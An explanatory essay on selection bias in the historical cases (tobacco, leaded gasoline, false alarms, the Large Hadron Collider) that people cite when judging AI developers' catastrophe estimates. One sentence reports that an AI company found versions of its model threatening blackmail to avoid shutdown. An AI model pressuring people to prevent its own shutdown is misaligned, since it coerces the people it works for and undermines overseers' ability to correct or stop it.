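# Selection bias in the historical cases used to judge AI developers

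## How past cases are used to judge AI developers

Several heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have put the chance that the technology causes a catastrophe at ten percent or more, and they continue to build it. People who want to explain or judge this conduct often look to the past for a comparison, such as cigarette makers or the companies that put lead in gasoline. Some past warnings proved right and others proved wrong, so someone who knows only one sort will get a skewed idea of what usually happens. This error is called selection bias, and it occurs when the cases a person examines differ from the cases the question concerns in a way that affects the answer.

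Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has several times estimated the chance that AI will go wrong. In July 2023 he told a conference that he expected things to go really well but saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong (Oreskovic, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, 2023). In an interview, he put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10 and 25 percent (*Making Sense of the Death Race*, in the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). In September 2025 he gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). He repeated the range of 10 to 25 percent in a June 2026 Bloomberg interview and argued that Anthropic's work lowers the probability more than it raises it,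 according to the summary published with the transcript (*Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said in October 2024 that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "goes bad". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) noted in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* that he was raising billions of dollars for xAI at the time. When an interviewer from The Economist reminded him of the figure in July 2026, he neither repeated nor withdrew it. He said in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) that the risk was "not zero", but that he could not stop the progress of AI even if he wanted to.

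Speakers mean different things by these numbers. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). The time limits also differ, and some speakers give none. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent, in support of a colleague who had resigned in protest. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm that followed among people who had not known that AI researchers share such estimates. Some industry leaders reject the fear altogether. That same month, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a general slowdown, while the head of the chip maker Nvidia dismissed the worries as "made up" (Martindale, *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, 2026).

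AI developers' conduct is puzzling partly because it contrasts with older kinds of engineering. According to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. The low end of Amodei's range, 10 percent, is ten thousand times that. The two figures are not equally well grounded, since engineers have built a great many bridges but there is no record of superintelligent machines, and the essay calls the AI numbers guesses. Still, 10 percent is a strange guess to hold about one's own product, and because that product has no record, people consult the records of other products.

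### Four questions for the past

At least four questions about AI developers send people to history, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing:

1. Can people proceed while believing their work dangerous?
2. How often do people with that belief proceed?
3. How often was the feared danger real?
4. Do makers disclose what they know?

Each needs a different set of cases.

One good case is enough to show that people can carry on with work they think is dangerous. The case must involve a *believed danger*, meaning one that the people doing the work thought was real at the time, whatever anyone found later. It must also show them *proceeding*, with or without precautions, rather than stopping or pausing. The outcome doesn't matter. If a chemist in 1900 was privately convinced that an experiment might blow up the street and ran it anyway, the case counts even if the experiment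 couldn't have done any serious harm.

Many popular examples are poor evidence of what people do when they admit that their work is dangerous. *Making Sense of the Death Race* lists a few talented people who harmed themselves, or may have, through their own work or mistakes. They include Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer killed by an experimental engine in 1930; Ronald Fisher, a statistician who smoked and disputed the evidence against cigarettes; and Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded gasoline. The essay notes that Fisher and Midgley had persuaded themselves that something dangerous was safe, whereas several heads of AI companies say openly that their technology is not safe. Valier is a closer match, assuming he knew that his engines could explode, but he mainly risked his own life.

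A *base rate* is the share of all cases of a given kind that have some feature, such as how often groups who believed their work was dangerous carried on with it. Calculating this rate requires counting the groups who held that belief and gave the work up, because a collection made up only of groups who carried on will give a rate of 100 percent whatever the true rate is. Before counting, researchers must also choose a *reference class*, the group of past cases to which the new case is taken to belong. Someone who groups AI companies with manufacturers of consumer goods will count different cases from someone who groups them with wartime weapons laboratories or academic biologists, and may get a different rate.

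A set of cases used to judge whether feared dangers were real must include warnings of every kind, regardless of who issued them or what the makers thought. A warning is a *true warning* if later evidence showed the danger to be real, and a *false alarm* if later evidence showed it to be absent or negligible. The two can be hard to tell apart because little harm may follow a true warning as well. An *averted danger* is a real danger that did no great harm because people acted on the warning. For example, if a smoke alarm sounds and the cook smothers a burning pan, someone who sees only the undamaged kitchen afterwards will mistake the warning for a false alarm. In *open cases*, such as AI catastrophe, the evidence does not yet settle whether the danger is real.

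Questions about disclosure require cases where we can compare what makers knew privately with what they told the public. The set should include companies that found a fault and promptly announced it, since a list of exposed cover-ups cannot show how common cover-ups are. Boeing's 737 MAX is a typical entry on such a list. According to *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, another page of the same online companion, two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and investigators attributed them to flaws in the flight control system that management had known about and played down.

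The comparison with AI is awkward here because the leaders in question announce the danger themselves. The complaint on that page is that they give it too little emphasis. In testimony to Congress, Amodei likened the AI models of the near future to cars and airplanes, which are very useful but can be lethal if badly designed or misused. According to the page, this is disingenuous because he puts the chance of a catastrophe for civilization at 10 to 25 percent. That is a fair criticism of his emphasis, but it is a weaker charge than concealment, since Amodei has stated the percentage in public more than once and asked in the same testimony for rigorous safety tests before release.

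### Belief, conduct and outcome

Knowing what the makers believed, what they did, and what happened is enough to tell which of these questions a past case can help answer. The table gives these facts for tobacco and leaded gasoline, with AI for comparison.

| Case | What the makers believed | What they did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | A company chemist had linked heavy smoking to lung cancer by 1953; executives insisted for decades that nobody had proved it | Kept selling cigarettes and disputed the evidence in public | About 100 million deaths in the twentieth century |
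| Leaded gasoline | Knew that the concentrated additive could poison workers; their belief about exhaust fumes is in dispute | Suspended sales for about a year, then sold it for decades | Deaths in the plants; lasting harm to children exposed to lead |
| Advanced AI | Some company heads put catastrophe at 10 percent or more; others dismiss the danger | Go on building; some also call for a general slowdown | Open |

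In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the American cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the medical literature for the company and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In January 1954 the main American manufacturers ran a joint advertisement in hundreds of newspapers, the "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", saying they believed their products were "not injurious to health". In 1963 the general counsel of another maker, Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memorandum that nicotine is addictive. In 1994 seven tobacco executives told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed 100 million people in the twentieth century and now kills more than seven million a year.

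Litigation over what the tobacco executives believed went on for years. They maintained that the science was unsettled, and some respected outsiders agreed. Fisher argued that a gene might both give people a taste for tobacco and cause lung cancer, and *Making Sense of the Death Race* leaves open the possibility that he was sincere. In 2006 Gladys Kessler, a United States federal judge, rejected the companies' account and found that they had known of the dangers for fifty years or more and had deceived the public about them. Her ruling rests on the companies' own papers and is good evidence of what the firms knew as organizations, but it does not establish that every executive who denied the danger privately believed it was real.

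**Leaded gasoline.** Midgley's team at General Motors found in December 1921 that a compound called tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and the first leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923. The makers knew the compound itself was poisonous. In 1922 Pierre du Pont, who headed General Motors and whose family firm would manufacture the additive, described it in a letter as very poisonous through the skin. Midgley insisted it was safe, though he got lead poisoning from it. After five workers died at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey in October 1924, and others died at plants elsewhere, the makers suspended sales in May 1925 while a government committee investigated. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. The United States banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Michael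 McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead from exhaust had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a combined 824 million points.

The dispute over leaded gasoline is about whether its manufacturers believed the lead in exhaust was harmless. Nobody seriously doubts that they thought the concentrated lead additive was dangerous to the people who handled it, but the larger harm came from small amounts of lead in the air that everyone breathed. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned of slow poisoning from exhaust. The industry's chief medical adviser, Robert Kehoe, argued for decades that the body could cope with such amounts. If he and the companies believed this, they knowingly accepted the danger to plant workers but were mistaken about the larger danger to the public. A writer who cites leaded gasoline as proof that companies knowingly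 poison the public is assuming, without saying so, that they didn't believe it.

There are eight possible kinds of case, depending on whether the makers believed in the danger, whether they proceeded and whether harm followed. In the tobacco case, the makers believed in the danger, proceeded and did harm, at least according to Kessler's findings. Leaded gasoline fits partly in that kind and partly in the kind where the makers proceeded and did harm without believing in the danger. In four of the eight kinds, the makers gave up the work, and neither example provides evidence about those. Both examples also differ from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some outsiders feared would destroy the Earth but its builders thought safe, and from early work on recombinant DNA, where the biologists themselves raised the alarm, paused some experiments and later resumed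 them.

### Selecting on the outcome

Tobacco and leaded gasoline are famous largely because of how they ended, and choosing cases for that reason is called *selecting on the outcome*. Suppose a parent wants to know how risky trampolines are and asks families at a hospital's fracture clinic. Every trampoline the parent hears about will have been involved in a broken bone. If the parent asks at a birthday party with a trampoline instead, the families might not report any broken bones. Both groups can be truthful, but neither can tell the parent how often trampolines break bones, because whether a family is at the clinic or the party depends on what happened to them. The parent can still learn a lot at the clinic about *how* the accidents occur.

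Selecting cases by their outcome is sometimes reasonable. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is a collection of case studies, with chapters on lead in petrol and the tobacco industry. Its editors state that most of the cases in it and in its 2001 predecessor are "false negatives", meaning that early warnings existed and no preventive action followed. That selection suits a study of how institutions come to ignore good warnings. But a reader who took the same chapters as a sample of warnings in general would conclude that warnings are nearly always right. The editors acknowledged that the first volume lacked cases of unnecessary precautions and that this was a gap to fill.

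When used to judge AI developers, a list of past disasters can still show that people are capable of going ahead with something they believe is dangerous, provided there is sound evidence that they believed it. But the list is a poor guide to how often people do this, or how often such fears come true. Someone who answers a warning about AI with a list of scares that came to nothing has also chosen cases by their outcomes, so that list is a poor guide to these frequencies too.

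## Which past cases people cite about AI

People who warn about AI mostly cite past dangers that were real. Many who doubt the warnings cite false alarms, even though these are harder to remember than disasters. The two groups also use their cases to answer different questions, some of which don't require a balanced list.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book that if anyone builds a machine much smarter than people, everyone will die. They expect readers to ask why anyone would build it, since the builders would die too, and *Making Sense of the Death Race* is their reply. They first consider the cynical answer that an engineer may believe AI will probably kill everyone, but also that quitting would hardly change the odds and staying pays extremely well. They quote Elon Musk, who said in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI until he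 realized it was coming with or without him, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is only part of the explanation, and they look to history for more.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite Isaac Newton as well as Valier, Fisher and Midgley. By their account, Newton spent decades on alchemy and went partly insane from mercury poisoning, but historians still disagree about the cause of his breakdown. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that it is "just not all that rare" for enthusiastic engineers to harm themselves with their inventions. Even one engineer killed by his own work shows that this can happen, but four examples from three centuries can't support a claim about how often it does. Someone would also have to count the rocket pioneers who survived, such as Hermann Oberth, who lived to 95.

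Later in the essay, Yudkowsky and Soares cite three more famous men to show how an attractive idea can mislead intelligent people. Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a cure for everything from cancer to heart disease. Napoleon spent nearly two years on the logistics of his invasion of Russia, but his plan required a decisive battle before thirty days of supplies ran out. He didn't get one in time, and he lost half a million soldiers. Thomas Edison paid an engineer to electrocute dogs to discredit alternating current, which a competitor was selling. Edison's campaign is the closest case on the list to a false alarm, since he exaggerated the danger of a technology that now supplies almost every home, but they use it only as an example of an intelligent man's bad idea.

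*Aren't people always panicking and overreacting to things?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, acknowledges that people sometimes overreact and that some social panics are groundless, but all its examples are real dangers: Germany in 1935, where some people dismissed the warning signs and died; the threat of nuclear war; and the damage to the ozone layer, which countries reversed by banning the chemicals responsible. It presents the last two as averted dangers, so the examples aren't all catastrophes. The page advises readers to look at the details of each case, because neither ignoring every warning nor believing every warning will work. This is sound advice, but the page includes no false alarms that readers could use to practice telling them from true warnings.

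### Amodei on cigarettes and opioids

Dario Amodei uses tobacco to argue for disclosure. In November 2025 he told the CBS program *60 Minutes* that AI companies could end up like the cigarette or opioid companies, which knew about dangers and did not talk about them. He was citing those companies as examples of conduct to avoid, so he didn't need a representative sample. He would have needed one to estimate how often feared dangers prove real, or how often companies hide them.

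Anthropic publishes some unflattering results. In May 2025 it reported that versions of its Opus model had threatened blackmail to avoid being shut down (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). In a June 2026 essay, Amodei explained why the company had first supported transparency laws. He wrote that rules written too early might have created pointless paperwork and missed the most serious risks. If developers had to disclose their safety procedures, tests and critical incidents, lawmakers could later use that information to write more precise rules. By September 2026 he was accusing his own industry of something close to what cigarette makers had done, saying that "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks, and he called for a slowdown (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

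Amodei cites tobacco as a reason to speak up, but a commentary in Fortune (2026) used aviation to give him nearly the opposite advice, which was to choose his words carefully or keep quiet. It argued that airlines had learned to stop using the word "safe", because a company that voices a fear about itself does worse than one that says nothing. Both industries have killed people, so how a case ended doesn't determine what lesson a writer will take from it.

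### The California report

Governments also draw on past cases. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, asked three scholars to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) examined three main cases: internet security, tobacco and fossil fuels.

The early internet served a small group of users who trusted one another, and its designers built in little protection against anyone else. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that he meant to count the machines online. It spread beyond his control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. The weaknesses remained even after a court had convicted Morris, and by the time the internet had become a commercial network they were very hard to remove. Some people cite this case to argue that governments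 should insist on safety early, while a technology's design is still easy to change.

The paper's discussion of tobacco focuses on how companies weakened regulation. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a single line on cigarette packs saying that smoking may be hazardous. The companies had lobbied for this mild wording and fought stronger versions, including a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones. The paper concludes that the public needs access to what companies know and an independent way to check it.

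Oil companies also had good information that they did not share. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil researchers later modeled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company told the public that such projections were uncertain. The paper uses this case to argue for outside assessment of AI companies' claims and to show that a prediction can be good evidence before any harm has occurred. This matters for AI because the worst feared harms have not happened.

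Three shorter cases illustrate regulation that worked. American regulators test pesticides for harm to people and the environment, but they allow emergency exemptions so that farmers don't lose their crops. Building codes specify details as small as the height of a stair, and builders still build houses. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968, over the car industry's opposition. A 1984 poll found that 65 percent of Americans still opposed mandatory seat belt laws. The government estimates that belts have since saved more than 8,900 lives a year. The reason given for keeping these cases short is that their lessons are quick to state, not that good outcomes are less likely.

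Others make the same kind of argument in the press. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, said that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licenses and are notorious for their queues. A commentary in Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. The two sides disagreed about how much regulation burdens an industry, not about whether a past warning had been right, so the relevant cases are past regulators, good and bad.

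Unlike most people who cite history, Bommasani and colleagues state a rule for choosing their cases. They focused on "critical junctures when regulation could have had a counterfactual impact", or moments when a different rule could have changed what happened. These could include false alarms, since a needless ban also changes what happens by depriving people of something useful. But someone who looks for moments when regulation would have mattered will tend to find moments when it would have prevented harm, and the danger was real in all six cases. The cases can teach a legislator how to deal with a real danger, but they are much less help in judging whether a danger is real or in estimating what would be lost by regulating one that isn't.

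The authors also caution against taking the comparison with tobacco and oil too far. They write that they don't mean to suggest that AI will follow the same path or that AI companies have the same motives. They point out that many of these companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks, but add that only time will tell whether the companies live up to their statements. This disclaimer makes the cases weaker evidence about what AI developers are like, but it leaves the argument for independent checks mostly intact, because people can want such checks without believing that developers are dishonest.

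The authors published a draft for comment in March 2025 and received more than 60 submissions, some of which criticized the choice of cases. Some respondents objected that AI companies publish safety reports and invite outside testing, and so are more cooperative than tobacco and fossil fuel companies were. Others complained that the cases mostly describe policy successes rather than failures, and proposed alternatives, which the authors do not name. Governments hardly succeeded with tobacco, so by failures these respondents may have meant regulation that backfired, of which the report has no example. The authors say they disagree with many of the criticisms. They revised the section to say more about incentives and about how state and federal rules interact, but their list of changes doesn't mention replacing any of the cases.

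### What sceptics cite

Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, has compared fears about AI with old fears about coffee. Coffee worried rulers as well as doctors. Charles II of England tried to close the coffeehouses in 1675 because he thought people were spreading sedition in them, which was not an absurd fear. LeCun has also called people who predict an AI apocalypse "apocalyptic cults", according to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. With that comparison, he alludes to many failed prophecies without naming any.

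The best-known list of past false alarms cited in the AI debate is probably in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He argued that every important new technology, including electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet, has set off a moral panic. He also cited two recent scares about jobs, over outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s. As evidence, he pointed readers to the Pessimists Archive, an online collection of old newspaper articles about the supposed dangers of inventions such as bicycles, radio and the Walkman.

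Andreessen admitted that many new technologies have had bad results, and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. Cars are on his list of panics, and they kill more than a million people a year, so at least some of the people who feared them had good reason to. The internet is on both his list and Bommasani and colleagues' list of harms. Both entries are defensible, because people had many different fears about the internet and some of them came true. Anyone sorting old technologies into true warnings and false alarms therefore has to say which warning they mean.

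The Pessimists Archive has the opposite bias to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. Neither collection is dishonest, since their titles show what they contain. But someone who read only the archive would think that people who worry about new technology are nearly always silly.

Some critics of AI warnings cite cases other than false alarms. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), Nicolas Kayser-Bril, the head of journalism at the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that talk of extinction serves the AI companies, and he compares them with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives are using a new strategy of drawing attention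 to enormous future dangers so that politicians will worry less about present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes. He adds that even the nuclear power industry always played down the risk of catastrophe.

Kayser-Bril has some evidence of inconsistency, since Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and none of them observed it. But this doesn't establish what they were trying to achieve, because a person can sincerely want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone. Kayser-Bril himself writes only that "perhaps" the moratorium had some other objective. His essay is most useful here for showing that the tobacco comparison isn't used only by people who fear an AI catastrophe. Amodei cites the cigarette makers to argue that companies should speak openly about danger, while Kayser-Bril uses the same case to argue that such openness can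 be a new way of avoiding regulation.

Other critics cite no past cases and instead question the motives of people who warn about AI. After Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it had stopped a large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI, LeCun wrote, according to Rogelberg, that the company was scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate its freely available competitors out of existence. Amodei has said that his concerns are genuine. He told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, that some of what he says can be checked now and the rest will depend on the future. Past scares and disasters can't settle this dispute, because it is about what particular people believe.

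### Two reviews of comparisons with AI

Finding out which kind of case is more common would require counting citations across many works. Two scholars have surveyed comparisons with AI on a large scale, but neither set out to make such a count.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language works and kept those that discussed a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations about AI. She sorted them by the problem they address: the early years of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions, or safety rules within a country.

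Most of these writers look at what happened when governments and scientists tried to control nuclear weapons, not at whether people were right to fear them. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, seeing it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and one lesson for AI is that rivals won't accept an agreement that locks in one country's lead. Another writer notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the bomb. He concludes that AI developers shouldn't leave safety work until just before they build something very powerful, since secrets leak and competitors will be close behind.

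Hatz found that comparing AI to nuclear weapons can be useful even where the two differ. The comparison gives people concepts such as deterrence, shows them what is likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. But she reports that some of the writers themselves acknowledge a problem with it, since the nuclear age happened only once and nobody can tell which parts were bound to happen and which were luck.

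Nuclear weapons would be hard to classify in a count of outcomes. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki did terrible harm, but the global nuclear war that many people feared has not happened, and Yudkowsky and Soares treat that war as an averted danger. A researcher would have to read each passage that cites nuclear weapons to know whether the writer meant Hiroshima or the Cold War.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas compiled a broader list of 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like…*. Twenty-two describe what AI is or how it works, such as a brain, a black box, an alien or a parrot. The rest describe how people relate to AI, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. Only a few refer to earlier technologies, including nuclear weapons, electricity and the internal combustion engine. Maas did not record how often people use each analogy. He called the list non-exhaustive and aimed to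 show how analogies influence policy.

Maas reports evidence that the choice of comparison matters. In a 2011 experiment, people who read about crime described as a "beast" tended to recommend tougher law enforcement. People who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health, though a majority still preferred law enforcement. Maas also notes that early debates about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures, drew heavily on asbestos and genetically modified crops. Asbestos is a clear case of a warning that proved true, while the main health fears about genetically modified crops have found little scientific support. So at least one earlier technology debate drew heavily on both a disaster and something close to a false alarm.

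### Do people cite false alarms less?

The table sorts the main examples by how the person who cites them presents the outcome.

| Who cites them | Real dangers that did harm | Real dangers averted or reduced | Unfounded fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Making Sense of the Death Race* | Rocket engines, smoking, mercury, leaded gasoline, vitamin C megadoses, Napoleon's invasion of Russia | None | None |
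| If Anyone Builds It | Nazi Germany | Nuclear war, ozone loss | Some panics, none named |
| Amodei on *60 Minutes* | Cigarettes, opioids | None | None |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Internet security, tobacco, fossil fuels | Pesticides, unsafe buildings, car crashes | None |
| Kayser-Bril | Tobacco, nuclear power | None | None |
| LeCun | None | None | Coffee, apocalyptic cults |
| Andreessen | None | None | Electric lighting, cars, radio, the internet, job losses |

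The claim that people cite false alarms less often holds for Yudkowsky and Soares, Amodei's interview and the California report, which together name more than a dozen real dangers and no groundless scares about a technology. It is wrong about LeCun and Andreessen, whose historical examples here are all supposed false alarms.

The evidence doesn't settle the question for the debate as a whole. Hatz and Maas surveyed far more material than a table could hold, but neither counted citations by outcome, and a few prominent works can't replace such a count. The answer might also depend on what people read. A legislator who reads the California report will mostly see tobacco and oil cited, while someone who follows LeCun on social media may see more about coffee.

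Both camps also lack a clear case in the table of developers who believed their own technology was dangerous and turned out to be wrong, which would be the closest comparison to AI. The false alarms that LeCun and Andreessen cite came mostly from outsiders. Coffee sellers did not think coffee would bring down the state, and radio manufacturers did not put a 10 percent chance on radio wrecking civilization, but several heads of AI companies make claims like these about their own product. Early recombinant DNA research is a possible example of such a case, since the biologists themselves were worried. People who write about AI do mention it, but often to present the 1975 Asilomar conference as a model of scientists restraining themselves, and less often as a scare that came to nothing.

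## The fear that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a particle accelerator in a 27-kilometer ring-shaped tunnel under the French-Swiss border. CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, built it to smash protons together at higher energies than any earlier accelerator. Before it started up in 2008, some people feared it would destroy the Earth. Unlike the scares about coffee and radio, this one produced a long technical record, because physicists had to explain why they thought the machine was safe and critics checked their reasoning.

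### What people feared

The critics feared three main disasters. A collision might make a microscopic black hole, an object so dense that nothing escapes its gravity, which might settle inside the Earth and slowly consume it. Or a collision might make a strangelet, a hypothetical speck of matter that contains a third type of quark besides the two found in ordinary atoms. If strangelets can turn ordinary matter into more strangelets, one might convert the whole planet into a dense ball about a hundred meters across. The most extreme fear was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest state of energy, and a violent collision might push a small region into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

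Public alarm began in 1999 over a different machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Walter Wagner wrote to Scientific American, worried that it might make black holes. Frank Wilczek, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, replied that this was not credible, but that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" of strangelets. He thought a strangelet disaster implausible. Even so, questions about the collider's safety then multiplied in the press, according to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009).

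Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers. In their 1999 report, they called an accelerator powerful enough to make a dangerous black hole "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Two years later, other physicists calculated that if space has hidden extra dimensions, gravity would be far stronger at very short distances and the LHC might make a black hole every second. This cast doubt on the official assurance, so it was reasonable to ask for a better one.

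Two German scientists became prominent critics of the LHC. Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist, calculated that the world might end just over five years after the first collisions at full energy. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, argued more cautiously that CERN had not ruled out every risk and suggested raising the energy in small steps.

Other opponents went to court. In Hawaii, Wagner and a co-plaintiff sued the United States Department of Energy, which had helped to fund the LHC, but the judge ruled that American involvement was too slight to give the court jurisdiction. A Swiss court dismissed a second case because CERN has legal immunity in Switzerland. In August 2008 the European Court of Human Rights refused to order a halt, in a brief email that gave no reasons. A German suit also failed, and the plaintiffs appealed. None of these courts ruled on whether the machine was safe. In September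 2008, before the LHC had collided any particles, a faulty electrical connection released a large amount of helium and ripped part of the machine from its anchors in the floor. The repairs took more than a year.

### The safety argument

CERN's first argument was that a tiny black hole would vanish almost at once. Stephen Hawking had calculated in 1974 that black holes lose mass by giving off radiation, and that small ones lose it fastest. One made at the LHC should last about a billionth of a billionth of a billionth of a second. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, give a more general reason to expect this. Quantum mechanics allows an object made from ordinary particles to decay back into them unless a conservation law forbids it, and Giddings and Mangano know of no law that would stop a black hole from decaying.

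However, nobody had observed Hawking's radiation. In 2004 William Unruh, a physicist whose earlier work had supported the idea, co-wrote a paper that called it an open question whether real black holes emit the radiation. Unruh said later that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate, but CERN now wanted an argument that would hold even if they didn't.

That argument relied on cosmic rays, particles from space that constantly strike the Earth, some with far more energy than the LHC can supply. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have hit the Earth since it formed, equivalent to running the LHC's whole experimental program about 100,000 times. The Sun is a bigger target and has been through the equivalent of about a billion such programs.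 If these collisions could make something that destroys planets or stars, it should have destroyed the Earth or the Sun by now.

The comparison is incomplete because cosmic-ray and LHC collisions leave their products moving at different speeds. When a truck hits a parked car, the wreckage slides on down the road, but when two identical trucks meet head-on, most of it stays where they met. A cosmic ray is like the truck that hits the parked car, so a black hole made by one would keep moving at nearly the speed of light and could pass straight through the Earth. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so a black hole made there might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. The Earth may therefore have survived cosmic rays only because any dangerous objects they made left quickly.

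Electric charge closes part of the gap. Quarks are charged, so most black holes made from colliding quarks would start out charged, and electrical forces slow a charged object as it passes through matter. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would stop charged black holes up to about half the largest mass the LHC could produce, and that the Sun would stop the heavier ones. Since the Earth and Sun still exist, charged black holes must be harmless. A dangerous black hole would have to lose its charge without evaporating. Those two processes depend on very similar quantum principles, so if physicists were wrong about one, they would probably be wrong about the other.

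Giddings and Mangano nevertheless assumed that this odd combination could happen, and calculated how fast a neutral, stable black hole would grow inside the Earth. It would start out much smaller than an atom and rarely run into anything. Its growth would depend on the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger, extra-dimensional form to its familiar one. If that distance is less than about 200 ångströms, or roughly the width of a hundred atoms, the stronger form would stop applying while the hole was still microscopic, and the Sun would die before the hole did any harm. If the distance is greater, the hole could consume the Earth sooner, but even in the worst case they considered, this would take at least 300,000 years.

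To rule out these faster cases, the paper considers two kinds of star dense enough to stop a neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray: white dwarfs, the compact remains of burnt-out stars, and neutron stars, which are denser still. If the distance were greater than about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed these stars well within their known lifetimes of a billion years or more. The two calculations overlap, so together they cover every distance. Both use pessimistic assumptions, with the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

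The survival of white dwarfs is also better evidence than the survival of the Earth, because people would still be here to notice if some white dwarfs had disappeared, but not if the Earth had. However, many white dwarfs are unsuitable because their magnetic fields reduce the energy of incoming cosmic rays, and Johnson notes that the argument depended on eight observed stars with suitable masses, ages and fields.

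Plaga raised two objections within weeks. He used another model of black holes to argue that one might grow fast enough to release the energy of a large nuclear explosion every second. He also suggested that black holes smaller than Giddings and Mangano had assumed might pass through white dwarfs. Giddings and Mangano replied that he had applied a formula inconsistently. The physicists who had devised the model also argued, with a colleague, that the black holes it described posed no danger. Johnson found no reply from CERN to the objection about size.

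Strangelets needed a separate argument. The LHC also collides lead nuclei, which produces temperatures above a trillion degrees, and Ellis and colleagues compared the chance of a strangelet forming in that heat to the chance of making an ice cube in a furnace. They also expected fewer strangelets than at Brookhaven, if any, because the matter would be spread more thinly. Physicists have since treated this kind of review as part of planning a collider. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the black hole analysis for a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's energy.

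### The Brookhaven limits

The earlier reviews for Brookhaven included numerical estimates of the risk. The laboratory's own reviewers based their argument on the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. These rays have caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on its surface, and if even one had produced a dangerous strangelet that came to rest there, the Moon would now be a ball of strange matter. A separate group at CERN based its argument on the rate at which stars explode, since a strangelet swept up into a new star would blow the star apart. This group concluded that the chance of a quick disaster over the collider's planned ten years was below 1 in 50 million, and that running the machine for 500 million years would therefore be safe.

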